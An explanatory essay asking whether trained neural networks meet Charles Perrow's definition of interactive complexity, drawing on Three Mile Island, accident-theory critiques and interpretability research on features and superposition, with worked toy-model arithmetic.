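# Are trained neural networks interactively complex in Charles Perrow's sense?

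## What did Perrow mean by interactive complexity, and what is a trained neural network?

Interactive complexity is the tendency of a system's parts to interact in ways that nobody planned or expected, and that the people running the system cannot see or cannot quickly understand. The American sociologist Charles Perrow introduced the term in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of accidents in nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, ships and other hazardous technologies. He argued that when a system has this property and also lacks slack between its parts, some accidents are inevitable. He called these accidents "normal" because they result from the nature of the system, though they may be rare.

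Perrow gave "interactive complexity" a fairly exact meaning, which he worked out for industrial plants with pumps and valves. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind current language models and image recognition, look like candidates for the term. People choose the outline of a network, an automatic procedure fills in the numbers, often billions of them, and the result sometimes behaves in ways that surprise its makers. But a system can be complex and surprising in the everyday sense without meeting Perrow's definition.

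### The definition

Perrow introduces the idea with a story in which two components of a plant or an aircraft fail and interact in a way nobody had imagined, starting a fire and silencing the fire alarm. The staff cannot work out what is happening at the time. Perrow names this tendency of failures to interact "interactive complexity" and calls it "a characteristic of a system, not of a part or an operator", in a passage from his book's introduction that Collins quotes in *Charles Perrow’s Normal Accidents*.

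A later chapter gives Perrow's working definition, which contrasts complex interactions with linear ones. Downer (2010) quotes the key words in *Anatomy of a Disaster*. Linear interactions are "expected" and "familiar", or at least "quite visible even if unplanned". Complex interactions are "unfamiliar" or "unexpected", and also "either not visible or not immediately comprehensible". An interaction must meet both conditions to count as complex. In an example from Perrow's book, a crane operator sees the cable give way above a boiler. Nobody planned for the load to hit the boiler, but the interaction is linear because the operator knows what is about to happen.

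The number of parts in a neural network, however large, does not settle whether the network is interactively complex, because Perrow does not use "complex" to mean large or technically advanced. His term "linear" is also unrelated to straight lines on a graph or linear equations. He counts universities as complex despite their modest technology, and the manufacture of fighter planes, which is far from simple, as linear. In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, he remarks that the jet engine is less complex and more linear than the piston engine it replaced.

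### Three Mile Island

Perrow built the theory on the accident at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979. Two loops of water carried heat away from the plant's reactor. Water in the primary loop passed through the core under high pressure and then heated the water in a secondary loop, turning it into steam that drove a turbine. Ohio University's course notes on *Normal Accidents* list the accident's four failures in order.

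About a cup of water leaked through seals in the equipment that purifies the secondary water. The leak probably caused a false control signal, and two pumps in the secondary loop stopped. The turbine shut down, and the core lost its normal outlet for heat.

Emergency pumps then started, as designed, but they were pushing against closed valves. Workers had closed the valves during maintenance two days earlier and had not reopened them. Two lights on the control panel might have revealed the mistake, but a repair tag hanging from a switch covered one of them. An operator confirmed that the pumps were running. Eight minutes passed before anyone found the closed valves.

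Heat and pressure rose in the primary loop. Control rods entered the core and stopped the chain reaction, but the fission products kept giving off heat, as they do for days. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure. It should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and about 32,000 gallons of cooling water, a third of the core's capacity, escaped through it over 140 minutes.

The remaining failure was in an indicator light. Perrow explains in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that the plant had installed the light to help operators monitor the same valve after it failed once before. The light showed only whether a signal had been sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. A signal to close had been sent, so the light indicated a closed valve while the valve was open. Operators could also check readings from the drain pipe, but these were already unreliable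 because the valve had been leaking for weeks.

All four failures occurred within thirteen seconds. High-pressure pumps then began forcing cold water into the core, and the operators had to decide how much to let in. No instrument directly measured the water level in the core. Pressure in the core was low, but readings from the pressurizer, a connected tank that normally holds a cushion of steam, were high and rising. An official of Babcock and Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, later called this "a mysterious performance" by the indicators. Steam forming in the core was distorting the readings. The operators had learned to avoid letting the pressurizer fill completely, because a shock could break the pipes without the steam cushion. So they cut back the water, and the core overheated further.

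More than half of the core melted. In his encyclopedia article, Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that kept the rest from melting. He notes that three of the four failures had happened before, while the new one was in the recently installed safety device. The staff would have easily handled any of the four on its own, he writes.

Perrow's own evidence shows that some people had foreseen the interaction behind the Three Mile Island accident, which is a weak point in his account. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio met a stuck relief valve of the same kind and cut back the water in the same way. They escaped damage, partly because the plant was running at about nine percent of capacity. Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had also described the dynamics of the later accident in a memo, with what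 Perrow calls remarkable prescience. Perrow answers that such warnings stand out only in hindsight, since utilities sent the regulator about 2,000 event reports a year, and that operators would still have needed to know which kind of accident was under way before the right instruction could help. This is a convincing defence of the operators but a weaker one of the manufacturer, whose own engineers spent months asking colleagues to warn the other plants. "Unexpected" has to mean unexpected by somebody, and the people in the control room at Three Mile Island were in a different position from the engineers who wrote memos.

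Other writers emphasize habits more than structure. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes a plant where staff had become used to improvising workarounds after years of minor faults, and offers this as a complement to Perrow's reading. Perrow concedes much of the point. He writes in the encyclopedia that the company does not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, but he was alarmed by the possibility that trying hard would not have been enough.

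### System accidents and component failure accidents

Perrow calls an event like Three Mile Island a system accident, or normal accident. He defines it in *Normal Accidents* as the "unanticipated interaction of multiple failures" (quoted in a 1985 review in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*). He adds that such interactions are typically "incomprehensible for some critical period of time".

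Component failure accidents are far more common. In these, one part fails and the consequences follow a path that an engineer could have predicted. Perrow's example is a dam. When part of a dam gives way, people understand what has happened, even if they may be unable to stop it. The first break may bring down the rest of the structure, but the accident comes from the failed part rather than from a hidden connection.

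Whether a disaster is a normal accident doesn't depend on its scale or on how sophisticated the technology was. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) denies that the nuclear disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima and the chemical release at Bhopal were normal accidents. Managers had neglected safety, and complexity made matters worse but was not the cause. This strictness is useful for neural networks, because a harmful or embarrassing output may have an ordinary explanation, such as bad data or a badly chosen goal. In that case, the size of the harm is not evidence of interactive complexity.

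Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that an accident can arise even when every part works as intended, if the parts interact unsafely. Perrow's definition of a system accident excludes such cases because it requires a failure, but his definition of a complex interaction allows them because it doesn't mention failure.

### Eight marks of a complex system

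Nobody can list unexpected interactions in advance, so Perrow looked for features that make them likely. His encyclopedia article names eight and pairs each with its opposite in a linear system. The middle column has plain-language explanations of the features.

| Mark of a complex system | What it means | Opposite in a linear system |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Parts with unrelated jobs sit close together, so trouble in one can reach the other | Spatial segregation |
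| Common-mode connections | Several functions depend on one part or supply, and its failure affects them all at once | Dedicated connections |
| Interconnected subsystems | Whole sections of the system feed into or draw on each other | Segregated subsystems |
| Limited substitutions | Staff cannot easily swap in another part, material or person | Easy substitutions |
| Feedback loops | The result of a process comes back and changes the process | Few feedback loops |
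| Multiple and interacting controls | One control affects several things, or several controls affect the same thing | Single-purpose, segregated controls |
| Indirect information | Operators infer the state of the system from signs of it | Direct information |
| Limited understanding | People know that a process works without fully knowing why | Extensive understanding |

An incident on an airliner over Iowa, which Collins also quotes from the book, illustrates proximity. It linked the coffee maker to the systems for stopping the aircraft, a link that no circuit diagram would have shown. A bundle of wires had chafed where it ran behind the coffee maker. One wire shorted to the coffee maker, which put a much larger current into the bundle and burned the insulation off the wires around it. Some of those wires led to the cockpit, where warning lights did not come on. The plane landed overweight,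 without landing flaps or reverse thrust, and overran the runway.

A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has interconnected subsystems by design, because this saves fuel. At Three Mile Island, the injection pumps were an interacting control, since the water that cooled the core could also fill the pressurizer. The relief valve's indicator light was a clear example of indirect information.

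The marks are evidence of interactive complexity but do not define it. A system could show several of them and go for years without a baffling interaction. Perrow gives no formula for combining them. *Accidents, Normal* does cite work by Wolf and Berniker that found workable measures of complexity and coupling for chemical plants, and Perrow judged that this work supported the theory. Most of the marks describe how a system is put together, but indirect information and limited understanding describe what people can know about it. Someone who relied on those two alone could call a system interactively complex merely because nobody had studied it properly.

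### Tight coupling

Tight coupling is the absence of slack between parts. In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot wait, steps must follow a fixed order, only one method will reach the goal, and the only spare capacity is what the designers built in. A disturbance in one part therefore reaches the next before anyone can intervene. Perrow treats coupling and complexity as separate variables. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can take back a bad decision. Complexity causes the unexpected interaction, as he put it in 2012, and coupling turns it into a cascade. In 1981 he still wrote of parts that are "highly interactive, or 'tightly coupled'" as if the phrases meant the same thing, and even in his mature theory the two variables overlap somewhat, since scarce substitutes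 appear in the lists for both. Dulac and colleagues go further and hold that tightly coupled designs lead to interactive complexity. Still, the dam and the university show that a system can have either property without the other.

### Two qualifications and three tests

Perrow treats complexity as a matter of degree and, strictly speaking, a property of interactions. He calls a system complex as shorthand for saying that it has more complex interactions than other systems do. He adds that linear interactions greatly outnumber complex ones in every system, including nuclear plants, which run mostly on planned, visible, well-understood sequences. An assembly line can still have a complex interaction occasionally, if only because its surroundings affect many of its parts at once.

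Showing that most of a neural network works in an orderly, traceable way therefore does not show that it lacks interactive complexity, since most of a reactor works that way too. One strange interaction in a network also proves little, because even the most linear systems can produce one. Whether a system is interactively complex depends on how often complex interactions occur and whether the way it is built keeps producing them.

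For a single event, Perrow's definitions come down to three tests:

1. Several parts or several failures combined to produce the outcome.
2. The combination was unplanned, or it was unfamiliar to the people dealing with it.
3. The combination was hidden, or people did not understand it in time.

The operators' experience at Three Mile Island passes all three tests. The falling crane load passes the first two but fails the third, because the operator can see it coming. A dam that breaks at a known weak point fails the first test, because one part gave way and the rest followed. The phrase "parts or failures" in the first test covers the case Dulac and colleagues describe, in which nothing has broken.

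### What a neural network is

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. The input list might stand for the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence. The output might be a set of probabilities, for instance that the photograph shows a cat or that the next word is "river".

The basic unit is the neuron, which has only a loose resemblance to a nerve cell. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a number of its own called a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation. With inputs x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b, the activation is

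a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

A common choice for f keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the weights are 0.5 and −1 and the constant is 4. Inputs of 2 and 3 give 1 − 3 + 4 = 2, so the activation is 2. If the second input rises to 6, the total is −1 and the activation is 0. Training also changes the constant, and people usually count it among the weights.

Neurons are arranged in layers. Those in the first layer take the input, those in the next take the activations of the first, and so on to the output. The function f has to bend somewhere, as the one above does at zero, because otherwise any stack of layers would reduce to a single layer. This bend makes the network nonlinear in the mathematical sense, which doesn't settle whether its interactions are linear in Perrow's sense.

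Most current language models use a design called the transformer, which alternates layers of neurons like these with attention layers that carry information from one position in the text to another. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion weights, 96 layers of each kind, and about 4.7 million neurons. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

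### How training sets the weights

A new network starts with random weights, and its output is useless. Training improves it by making repeated small changes to the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error that the developers choose. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. At 0.9, it falls to about 0.11.

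The next step is to ask of every weight how the loss would change if that weight were slightly larger. Calculus supplies the answer as a slope, and an algorithm called backpropagation works out the slopes for all the weights together, starting at the output and moving back through the layers. The training program then moves each weight a little way downhill:

new w = old w − η × (slope of the loss with respect to w).

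The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. If the slope for some weight is 0.2 and η is 0.01, the weight goes down by 0.002. The program then takes another batch of examples and repeats the process, often hundreds of thousands of times. This process is called gradient descent, and practical versions refine the size and direction of the steps.

Each slope depends on the current values of the other weights, so a change that helps in one state of the network might do harm in another. Gradient descent therefore finds values for each weight that work with the rest of the network as it is at that moment, not a value that is right on its own. Nothing in the procedure requires that a neuron have only one function, or that neurons with different functions not interfere with each other.

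Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a network that already works, using a smaller set of data. A company might take a model that has learned to continue any text and fine-tune it on examples of helpful conversation, or on legal documents. Some methods replace the fixed examples with scores from human raters or an automatic check, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Fine-tuning may alter all the weights or only a chosen few, and it needs far less computation than the original training.

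### What people design and what training finds

The people who build a neural network mainly choose its architecture, its training data and its objective. The architecture is the number and kind of layers, the number of neurons in each, and which neurons connect. The builders choose the data without reading all of it when it is a collection of text from the internet, which is far too large for anyone to read. The objective is the loss or score that training should improve. The builders also make many smaller choices, such as the learning rate and when to stop training.

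Training sets the weights, which determine what each neuron does. No engineer decides that a certain neuron will respond to plural nouns or that a group of neurons will do addition. If a network contains such neurons, they developed because they lowered the loss, and researchers have to discover them afterwards by experiment.

A nuclear plant is nearly the reverse of a trained network. Its engineers knew the purpose of every valve before construction began, but nobody could look inside the core during the accident. Anyone who has the network's file can read every weight and record every activation, but they have no statement of what the parts are for. They can also stop the calculation halfway, change one number and run it again, as often as they like. With the weights fixed, the same input gives the same activations, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware.

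Perrow's tests need some adjustment before they fit a trained network. His theory concerns "systems that humans design, build and run", and "unplanned" has a clear meaning where a plan exists for each part. A network's designers plan the architecture, the data and the objective, but not the individual weights. The result of the third test can depend on who applies it. A researcher with a copy of the network can study a single output for months, while a person who relies on that output may have seconds, so the same interaction can be plain to the researcher and hidden from the user. "Failure" is also harder to apply, because nobody specified what a particular neuron should do, whereas the relief valve at Three Mile Island had plainly failed when it stayed open, since its designers meant it to close.

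## What counts as a part of a neural network, and when has a part failed?

Perrow defined a system accident in terms of failures, so anyone who applies his theory needs a list of parts and a way to tell when one of them has failed. A power plant's drawings and manuals give this information. A trained network comes with no such list or test for failure, so the analyst has to choose the parts, and that choice can determine in advance whether a bad answer looks like an interaction.

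### Perrow's four levels

Perrow divides a plant into four levels, and the Ohio University course notes *Book Review* illustrate them. A valve or a meter is a part. Parts that perform a function together, such as those of a steam generator, make up a unit. Several units make up a subsystem, such as the secondary cooling loop with its steam generator, pumps and pipes. The system is the whole plant, with perhaps one or two dozen subsystems. The scheme also counts a miner as a part and a reactor operator as a subsystem, but places a family living downwind outside the system.

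Perrow calls damage an incident if it stays within a part or a unit, and an accident if it disrupts a subsystem or the whole system. When he wrote his book, American nuclear plants were filing roughly 3,000 event reports a year, and he estimated that 90 percent of them described incidents. Of the remaining 300, he thought that perhaps 5 to 10 percent, or 15 to 30 a year, were system accidents.

In Perrow's definitions, a "component" can be a part, a unit or a subsystem. Several components can fail in a component failure accident, provided the failures are "linked in an anticipated sequence". His encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, lists equipment, design, procedures, operators, supplies and the environment as things that can fail.

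### Candidates inside a network

A network's architecture also has levels, with weights grouped into neurons, neurons into layers, and layers into the model. But Perrow's units and subsystems are groups of parts that perform a function, and the functions in a trained network do not closely match the levels of its architecture.

A single weight is the smallest candidate for a part, but it has no function on its own. A weight of −1 makes an input count against a neuron's activation, and whether that is useful depends on what the input stands for and what later layers do with the result. A weight can break in one literal sense, when a fault in a memory chip alters the stored number. This ordinary hardware failure has little to do with why networks give strange answers.

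A neuron is more like one of Perrow's units, because it combines many weights into one activation. Researchers have found that some neurons seem to have several functions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that many neurons respond to mixtures of different inputs. It describes one in an image-recognition network that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

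Each attention layer contains attention heads that run in parallel; GPT-3 has 96 per layer. For each position in the text, a head calculates how much to draw from each earlier position and copies information across in those proportions. One head might connect a pronoun with a name, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, reports that heads can also have several unrelated functions. Whole layers are no better as candidates for parts, since some representations seem to spread across several layers.

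A feature is a pattern of activation that stands for one property of the input, such as a topic or a grammatical number. Bricken and colleagues treat each feature as a direction in the space of activations. Take a layer with only two neurons, and suppose that plural nouns raise their activations in the ratio 3 to 4. The feature's direction is then (0.6, 0.8), and a feature strength of 5 gives activations of 3 and 4. In a full layer, the activations are roughly a sum of many such contributions:

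x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant list, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input. There can be more features than neurons if the directions overlap, which is called superposition.

To find the directions, Bricken and colleagues trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activations of a 512-neuron layer while keeping few features active at a time. The main analysis used a "dictionary" of 4,096 features, and the largest run used 131,072. The researchers chose these numbers, so they partly decided how many parts to count. The features found also depend on the text used to build the dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which dictionaries built from general text lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries built from chat text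 had them. They add that the field has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

A circuit is the closest thing in a network to Perrow's subsystem. It is a small set of connected units, which may be neurons, heads or features, that together carry out a task. Researchers look for circuits by tracing which units affect a result and by ablation, which means switching a unit off, or setting it to its average value, and measuring what changes. One small transformer learned to add numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock, using a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves. Researchers understood the method only after the network had learned it.

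Accident investigators already treat some groups of parts as subsystems even though nobody drew them that way on a plan. Ladkin, a computer scientist, gives an example in a report on how to classify the parts of aircraft. A China Airlines jet that crashed at Taipei in 1998 had strayed from the correct altitude on its approach, so an analyst can study an "altitude control system" that includes the sensors, the displays, the pilot's eyes and brain, the control stick and part of the autopilot. These parts belong together because they form a causal chain towards a goal, even if the aircraft's builders never thought of them as one system. The membership can change, since the autopilot belongs to the chain only while it is engaged. A circuit in a neural network can be called a subsystem on the same grounds, and its members may also vary with the input.

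### How the choice changes the verdict

Suppose an airline runs a chat assistant made of a language model, a search tool, a filter and a web page. A customer with a cricket bat asks whether a bat can travel in the cabin, and the assistant replies with the rules for live animals. Researchers then examine the model and find that "bat" activated a sports feature and, more weakly, an animal feature, while "travel in the cabin" activated a feature for pets on planes. Together, the animal and pet features outweighed the sports feature.

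| Choice of components | Description of the event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Model, search tool, filter, web page | The model gave a wrong answer and the page displayed it | Component failure |
| Features | Several features responded as they usually do, and their combined effect was wrong | Interaction |
| Weights | Billions of weights contributed, as they do to every answer | Interaction, but so is every correct answer |

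Every row describes the same event. Ladkin makes this point with two flight-control computers on an Airbus A320. He imagines each waiting for a message from the other, so neither ever sends anything. Neither computer has failed, so this is an interaction failure. But if the analyst treats the pair as one component, that component has failed. Ladkin doubts that any unit stays indivisible under every reasonable classification. Even a pilot has parts, such as her heart, whose failure can make her lose attention.

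Researchers can choose what counts as a component without making the verdict arbitrary. Anyone may pick two whole numbers that add up to 30, as Ladkin remarks, but the sum is not a matter of choice. Similarly, once researchers have settled on a list of features, an experiment can show whether one or several of them produced an answer. The list has to allow for both results, however. Counting each weight as a component would make every answer a combination of many components, and counting the whole model as the only component would rule out combinations altogether.

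The list of parts should also be complete. By Ladkin's test, something is missing from the list if a system has failed and neither its specification nor any listed part is at fault. Current lists of features are incomplete. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with a reconstruction from 16 million features. The altered model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The list had left out something useful, so showing that every listed feature behaved normally would not show that the rest of the network had.

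### The large model as one component

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue against treating a large model as a single component. They observe that tests for accuracy, fairness or alignment measure properties of a component, and that good components do not guarantee a safe system. They argue that a large model merges "a vast array of components, inputs, and human discretion" into one item, so calling it a single component does not rule out interactions inside it.

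Their health-care example shows how this can hide a human choice. A machine-learning model selected patients for extra care by predicting what each would cost, as a stand-in for how ill each was. Because of structural inequalities, Black patients in the United States spend less on care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been explicitly concerned about bias. Saying only that the model failed would be misleading, because it may have predicted costs very well and the mistake was the developers' choice of what to predict.

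Kroll and colleagues are right that counting a model as one component does not make it simple. Their argument is weaker as evidence that the model's parts interact in Perrow's sense, because they mainly discuss the organisations around a model and report no experiments on its internals. Examining a component's internals can also reveal a simple cause. In the health-care case, one bad choice led to harm in a way that is easy to follow once somebody points out the choice, and Perrow counts faulty design among the things that can fail. The case is therefore closer to a component failure accident than to Three Mile Island.

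### What failure means when nothing breaks

When a network gives a wrong answer, the chips still carry out every multiplication and addition correctly, using the same weights that gave the right answer to another question. No part has stuck, as the relief valve did at Three Mile Island. Saying that a part of the network failed therefore requires a standard that the part did not meet.

The developers' specification is one such standard. It may require a model to give accurate answers and refuse to help with crimes, and the answer about the bat violates the first requirement. Ladkin distinguishes two kinds of error. If a system does not do what its specification requires, the design or the implementation is wrong. If it does and the result is still inappropriate, the specification is wrong, as it was in the health-care case. Kroll and colleagues add that engineers judge a component against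 its specification under assumed conditions, so it can pass every test and then meet conditions that nobody considered. But a specification for a language model covers the model's behaviour, not its neurons or features, so by this standard only the model as a whole can fail.

The other standard is the job for which training selected the part. Suppose a feature responds to plural nouns, and later layers use it to choose the form of the verb. The feature exists because this arrangement lowered the loss, much as hearts exist because pumping blood kept animals alive. Parts inside the network can fail by this standard. This feature fails if it stays inactive after "geese" and the model writes "the geese flies".

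It can be hard to say what that job is, because training lowers the average loss whether or not each part ends up with a single job. Bricken and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Only one feature is present at a time, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model can predict the next token with certainty when A is present, but must choose among three equally likely tokens otherwise. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always has to choose between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. A researcher who had labelled this "the A neuron" might mistake its response to B for a malfunction, although training selected that response too.

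Rare errors also make it hard to say whether a part has failed. If a feature responds wrongly to one input in ten thousand, and correcting it would raise the loss on the rest, then the error is part of the feature's normal operation. On inputs unlike anything in the training data, a part may have no function that it could fail to perform.

The two standards can also conflict. When a model trained only to predict internet text repeats a popular myth, it does what training selected it to do, because people often write the myth. But its developers may have wanted it to tell the truth. Fine-tuning on accurate answers can bring the two standards closer together, but the developers still judge the model by what they intended, even though the weights reflect only what lowered the loss.

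### Accidents without a failed component

Dulac and colleagues, who include the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, object that accidents can happen even when every component works. Leveson builds this objection into the definitions in her lecture notes, *Software System Safety* (2004). She defines component failure accidents as those involving one or more component failures, and system accidents as those arising from interactions among components, possibly without any component having failed.

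Leveson's example is a chemical reactor whose computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave the controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, when it had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water. As its requirements specified, it sounded the alarm and held the water at a low flow, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

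More reliable components would not have prevented this accident, which is why Leveson separates safety from reliability. *System safety* (2018), a discussion of her work, quotes her point that improving one subsystem may make the whole system perform worse because of how its components interact.

A defender of Perrow could say that the instruction to leave the controls alone failed at the reactor. *Accidents, Normal* includes design and procedures among the things that can fail, and Ladkin argues that a specification is literally a part of the system. But if every bad outcome proves that the design failed, every accident contains a failure by definition, and the word "failure" no longer helps to tell accidents apart. This defense is even less useful inside a network, where nobody wrote instructions for individual neurons or features.

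If Leveson and her co-authors are right, Perrow's definition of a complex interaction does not need to change, and his definition of a system accident only needs to drop the requirement that the interacting parts be faulty. That requirement has to be replaced, because many parts of a network combine to produce every output, including the good ones. The new requirement can be that the system as a whole produces a bad result, judged by the developers' specification.

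If no part has to fail, such events also need not be rare. Perrow's accidents are rare partly because several separate failures have to coincide, as they did at Three Mile Island. An interaction among working parts requires only the right conditions, so in a network with fixed weights, a common question could set off the same interaction thousands of times a day.

### A working choice of parts

To study the inside of a network, it is most useful to treat the trained network as the system and its features and circuits as the components. Like Perrow's units and subsystems, features and circuits are groups with a function. Many experiments measure neurons or attention heads instead, and these can serve as components where researchers have shown what they do. For questions about a product that contains the model, it is sensible to treat the whole model as a component.

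Researchers should identify a feature or circuit from its behaviour on other inputs before they use it to explain a bad answer, because otherwise they could divide any error into as many parts as they liked. They also need an ablation or a similar experiment to show that changing the part changes the answer. Because they choose how many features the dictionary has, they should check the result with dictionaries of different sizes. An interaction that appears with 4,096 features and disappears with 131,072 may be a product of the dictionary rather than the network.

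## Do superposed representations create the hidden connections that Perrow described?

If a network's components are its features, the network is interactively complex only if features affect one another in ways that nobody planned and people cannot readily see. Superposition is a reason to expect such effects, because features' directions overlap and one feature can therefore cause a false reading in another, which researchers call interference. Interference resembles the link between the coffee maker and the warning lights on the airliner over Iowa.

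The account comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They trained very small networks on invented data, so they knew every feature in advance and could see where the trained network represented it.

### The toy model

The toy network receives a list of feature strengths, x, compresses it into a shorter list, h, and then tries to rebuild the original:

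h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights in which each column gives the direction the network uses to store one feature. Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying h by Wᵀ produces one reading per feature, which measures how far h extends in that feature's direction. The bias, b, shifts each reading up or down by a constant. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, and the researchers can make errors on some features count for more than others.

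The matrix WᵀW contains all the possible interference between features. If every direction has length 1, the entry for two features is the cosine of the angle between their directions. When the directions are at right angles, the entry is zero and neither feature interferes with the other. But two dimensions allow only two directions at right angles, so a network with five features to store in two dimensions must either leave out three or let the directions overlap.

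Elhage and colleagues found that the outcome depends on how often the features occur. When features were present in most examples, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and did not represent the rest. As the researchers made the features rarer, the network stored more of them, and eventually all five, arranged as the corners of a regular pentagon. Rare features can share dimensions because they are seldom present together. Many texts mention cricket or tax law, but an overlap between those two features does harm only in the few that mention both.

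### Five features in two dimensions

In the pentagon, each direction is 72 degrees from the next. Neighbouring features overlap by cos 72°, or 0.31, and features two steps apart overlap by cos 144°, or −0.81. The table uses a bias of −0.31 for every feature, which is just enough to cancel the false readings that one feature causes in its neighbours.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
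|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 present: readings | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Feature 1 present: output | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 3 present: readings | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Features 1 and 3 present: output | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is present, features 2 and 5 get false readings, but the bias removes them. The output is right except that feature 1 comes out at 0.69 instead of 1. Training can correct this by making the directions about 1.2 times as long and adjusting the bias to match.

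When features 1 and 3 are both present, their readings add together. Feature 3 alone gives readings of −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81. The directions of features 1 and 3 are mostly opposed, so the two nearly cancel and the reading for each drops to 0.19. Each also adds 0.31 to the reading for feature 2, which lies between them. Only feature 2 is left after the bias, so the network outputs a feature that is absent and misses both features that are present.

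No later layer could repair this mistake, because the two neurons have activations of 0.19 and 0.59, and feature 2 would produce the same activations on its own at a strength of 0.62.

Only some combinations go wrong. When neighbouring features 1 and 2 are both present, each raises the other's reading to 1.31, and the bias brings both back to 1, the correct answer. Five of the ten possible pairs are neighbours and are read correctly. The other five fail in the same way as features 1 and 3.

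### Why training settles on an arrangement that makes mistakes

Suppose each feature is present in 1 percent of examples, independently of the others and with a strength of 1. Features 1 and 3 then occur together in one example out of 10,000, and any of the five bad pairs in about one out of 2,000. The pentagon's average squared error is about 0.0056, mostly from features that occur alone and are reconstructed at 0.69 instead of 1. If the network instead gave two features a dimension each and ignored the other three, each ignored feature would add an error of 1 in 1 percent of examples, for a total average of about 0.03. The pentagon's error is less than a fifth of that, so gradient descent favours it.

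The result reverses when features are common. If each feature is present half the time, the pentagon's loss is about 1.5. A network that dedicates each of its two dimensions to a single feature has a loss of 0.75, because it can output 0.5 for each feature it ignores.

Interference between two features should typically be weaker in a large network than in the pentagon. In a space with d dimensions, two directions chosen at random typically overlap by only about 1/√d. GPT-3 passes information between layers as a list of 12,288 numbers, so the typical overlap there would be about 0.009. About 34 features would have to push a reading the same way to match the 0.31 that a single neighbour causes in the pentagon. For comparison, a 2023 follow-up experiment on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread used 10,000 features, each absent from 99.9 percent of examples, so about ten were present at a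 time. However, the directions in a trained network are not random, and some pairs may overlap far more than average.

### Proximity, common modes and indirect information

The toy network has at least three of the characteristics Perrow attributed to complex systems. The most obvious is proximity. Features 1 and 3 may be unrelated to feature 2, and they affect it only because of where training placed them. A diagram of each feature's function would not show this link.

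The shared neurons are a common-mode connection, since two neurons serve five functions. Switching off the first neuron would damage all five features, by amounts that depend on their angles. Feature 1 would vanish. The reading for feature 3 or 4, when that feature is active, would fall from 1 to 0.35, while the reading for feature 2 or 5 would fall only to 0.90.

Later layers also depend on indirect information, because they receive activations rather than the features themselves. The operators at Three Mile Island were in a similar position when they inferred the position of the relief valve from its indicator light. A high reading for feature 2 usually means that feature 2 is present, but features 1 and 3 together also produce one.

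The mistake in the example clearly passes the first two of the three tests, since two features combined to cause it and nobody planned the combination. Whether it passes the third, by being hidden, depends on the size of the network. In the pentagon, a person can find every bad pair with a page of arithmetic. A dictionary of a million features has about 500 billion pairs, and even checking every pair would miss an error caused by dozens of small overlaps at once.

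The comparison with Perrow fails in one important respect, which is that training takes the harm from interference into account. Nobody who wired the airliner had weighed the danger of a chafed wire behind the coffee maker against the convenience of running the wires there. In a network, every error that interference causes on the training data adds to the loss, and gradient descent reduces overlaps that increase the loss more than they lower it. Elhage and colleagues found that features which often occur together tend to end up at right angles, where they do not interfere. Interference is therefore the result of a tradeoff, more like the heat exchangers that a chemical plant installs to save fuel than like an oversight.

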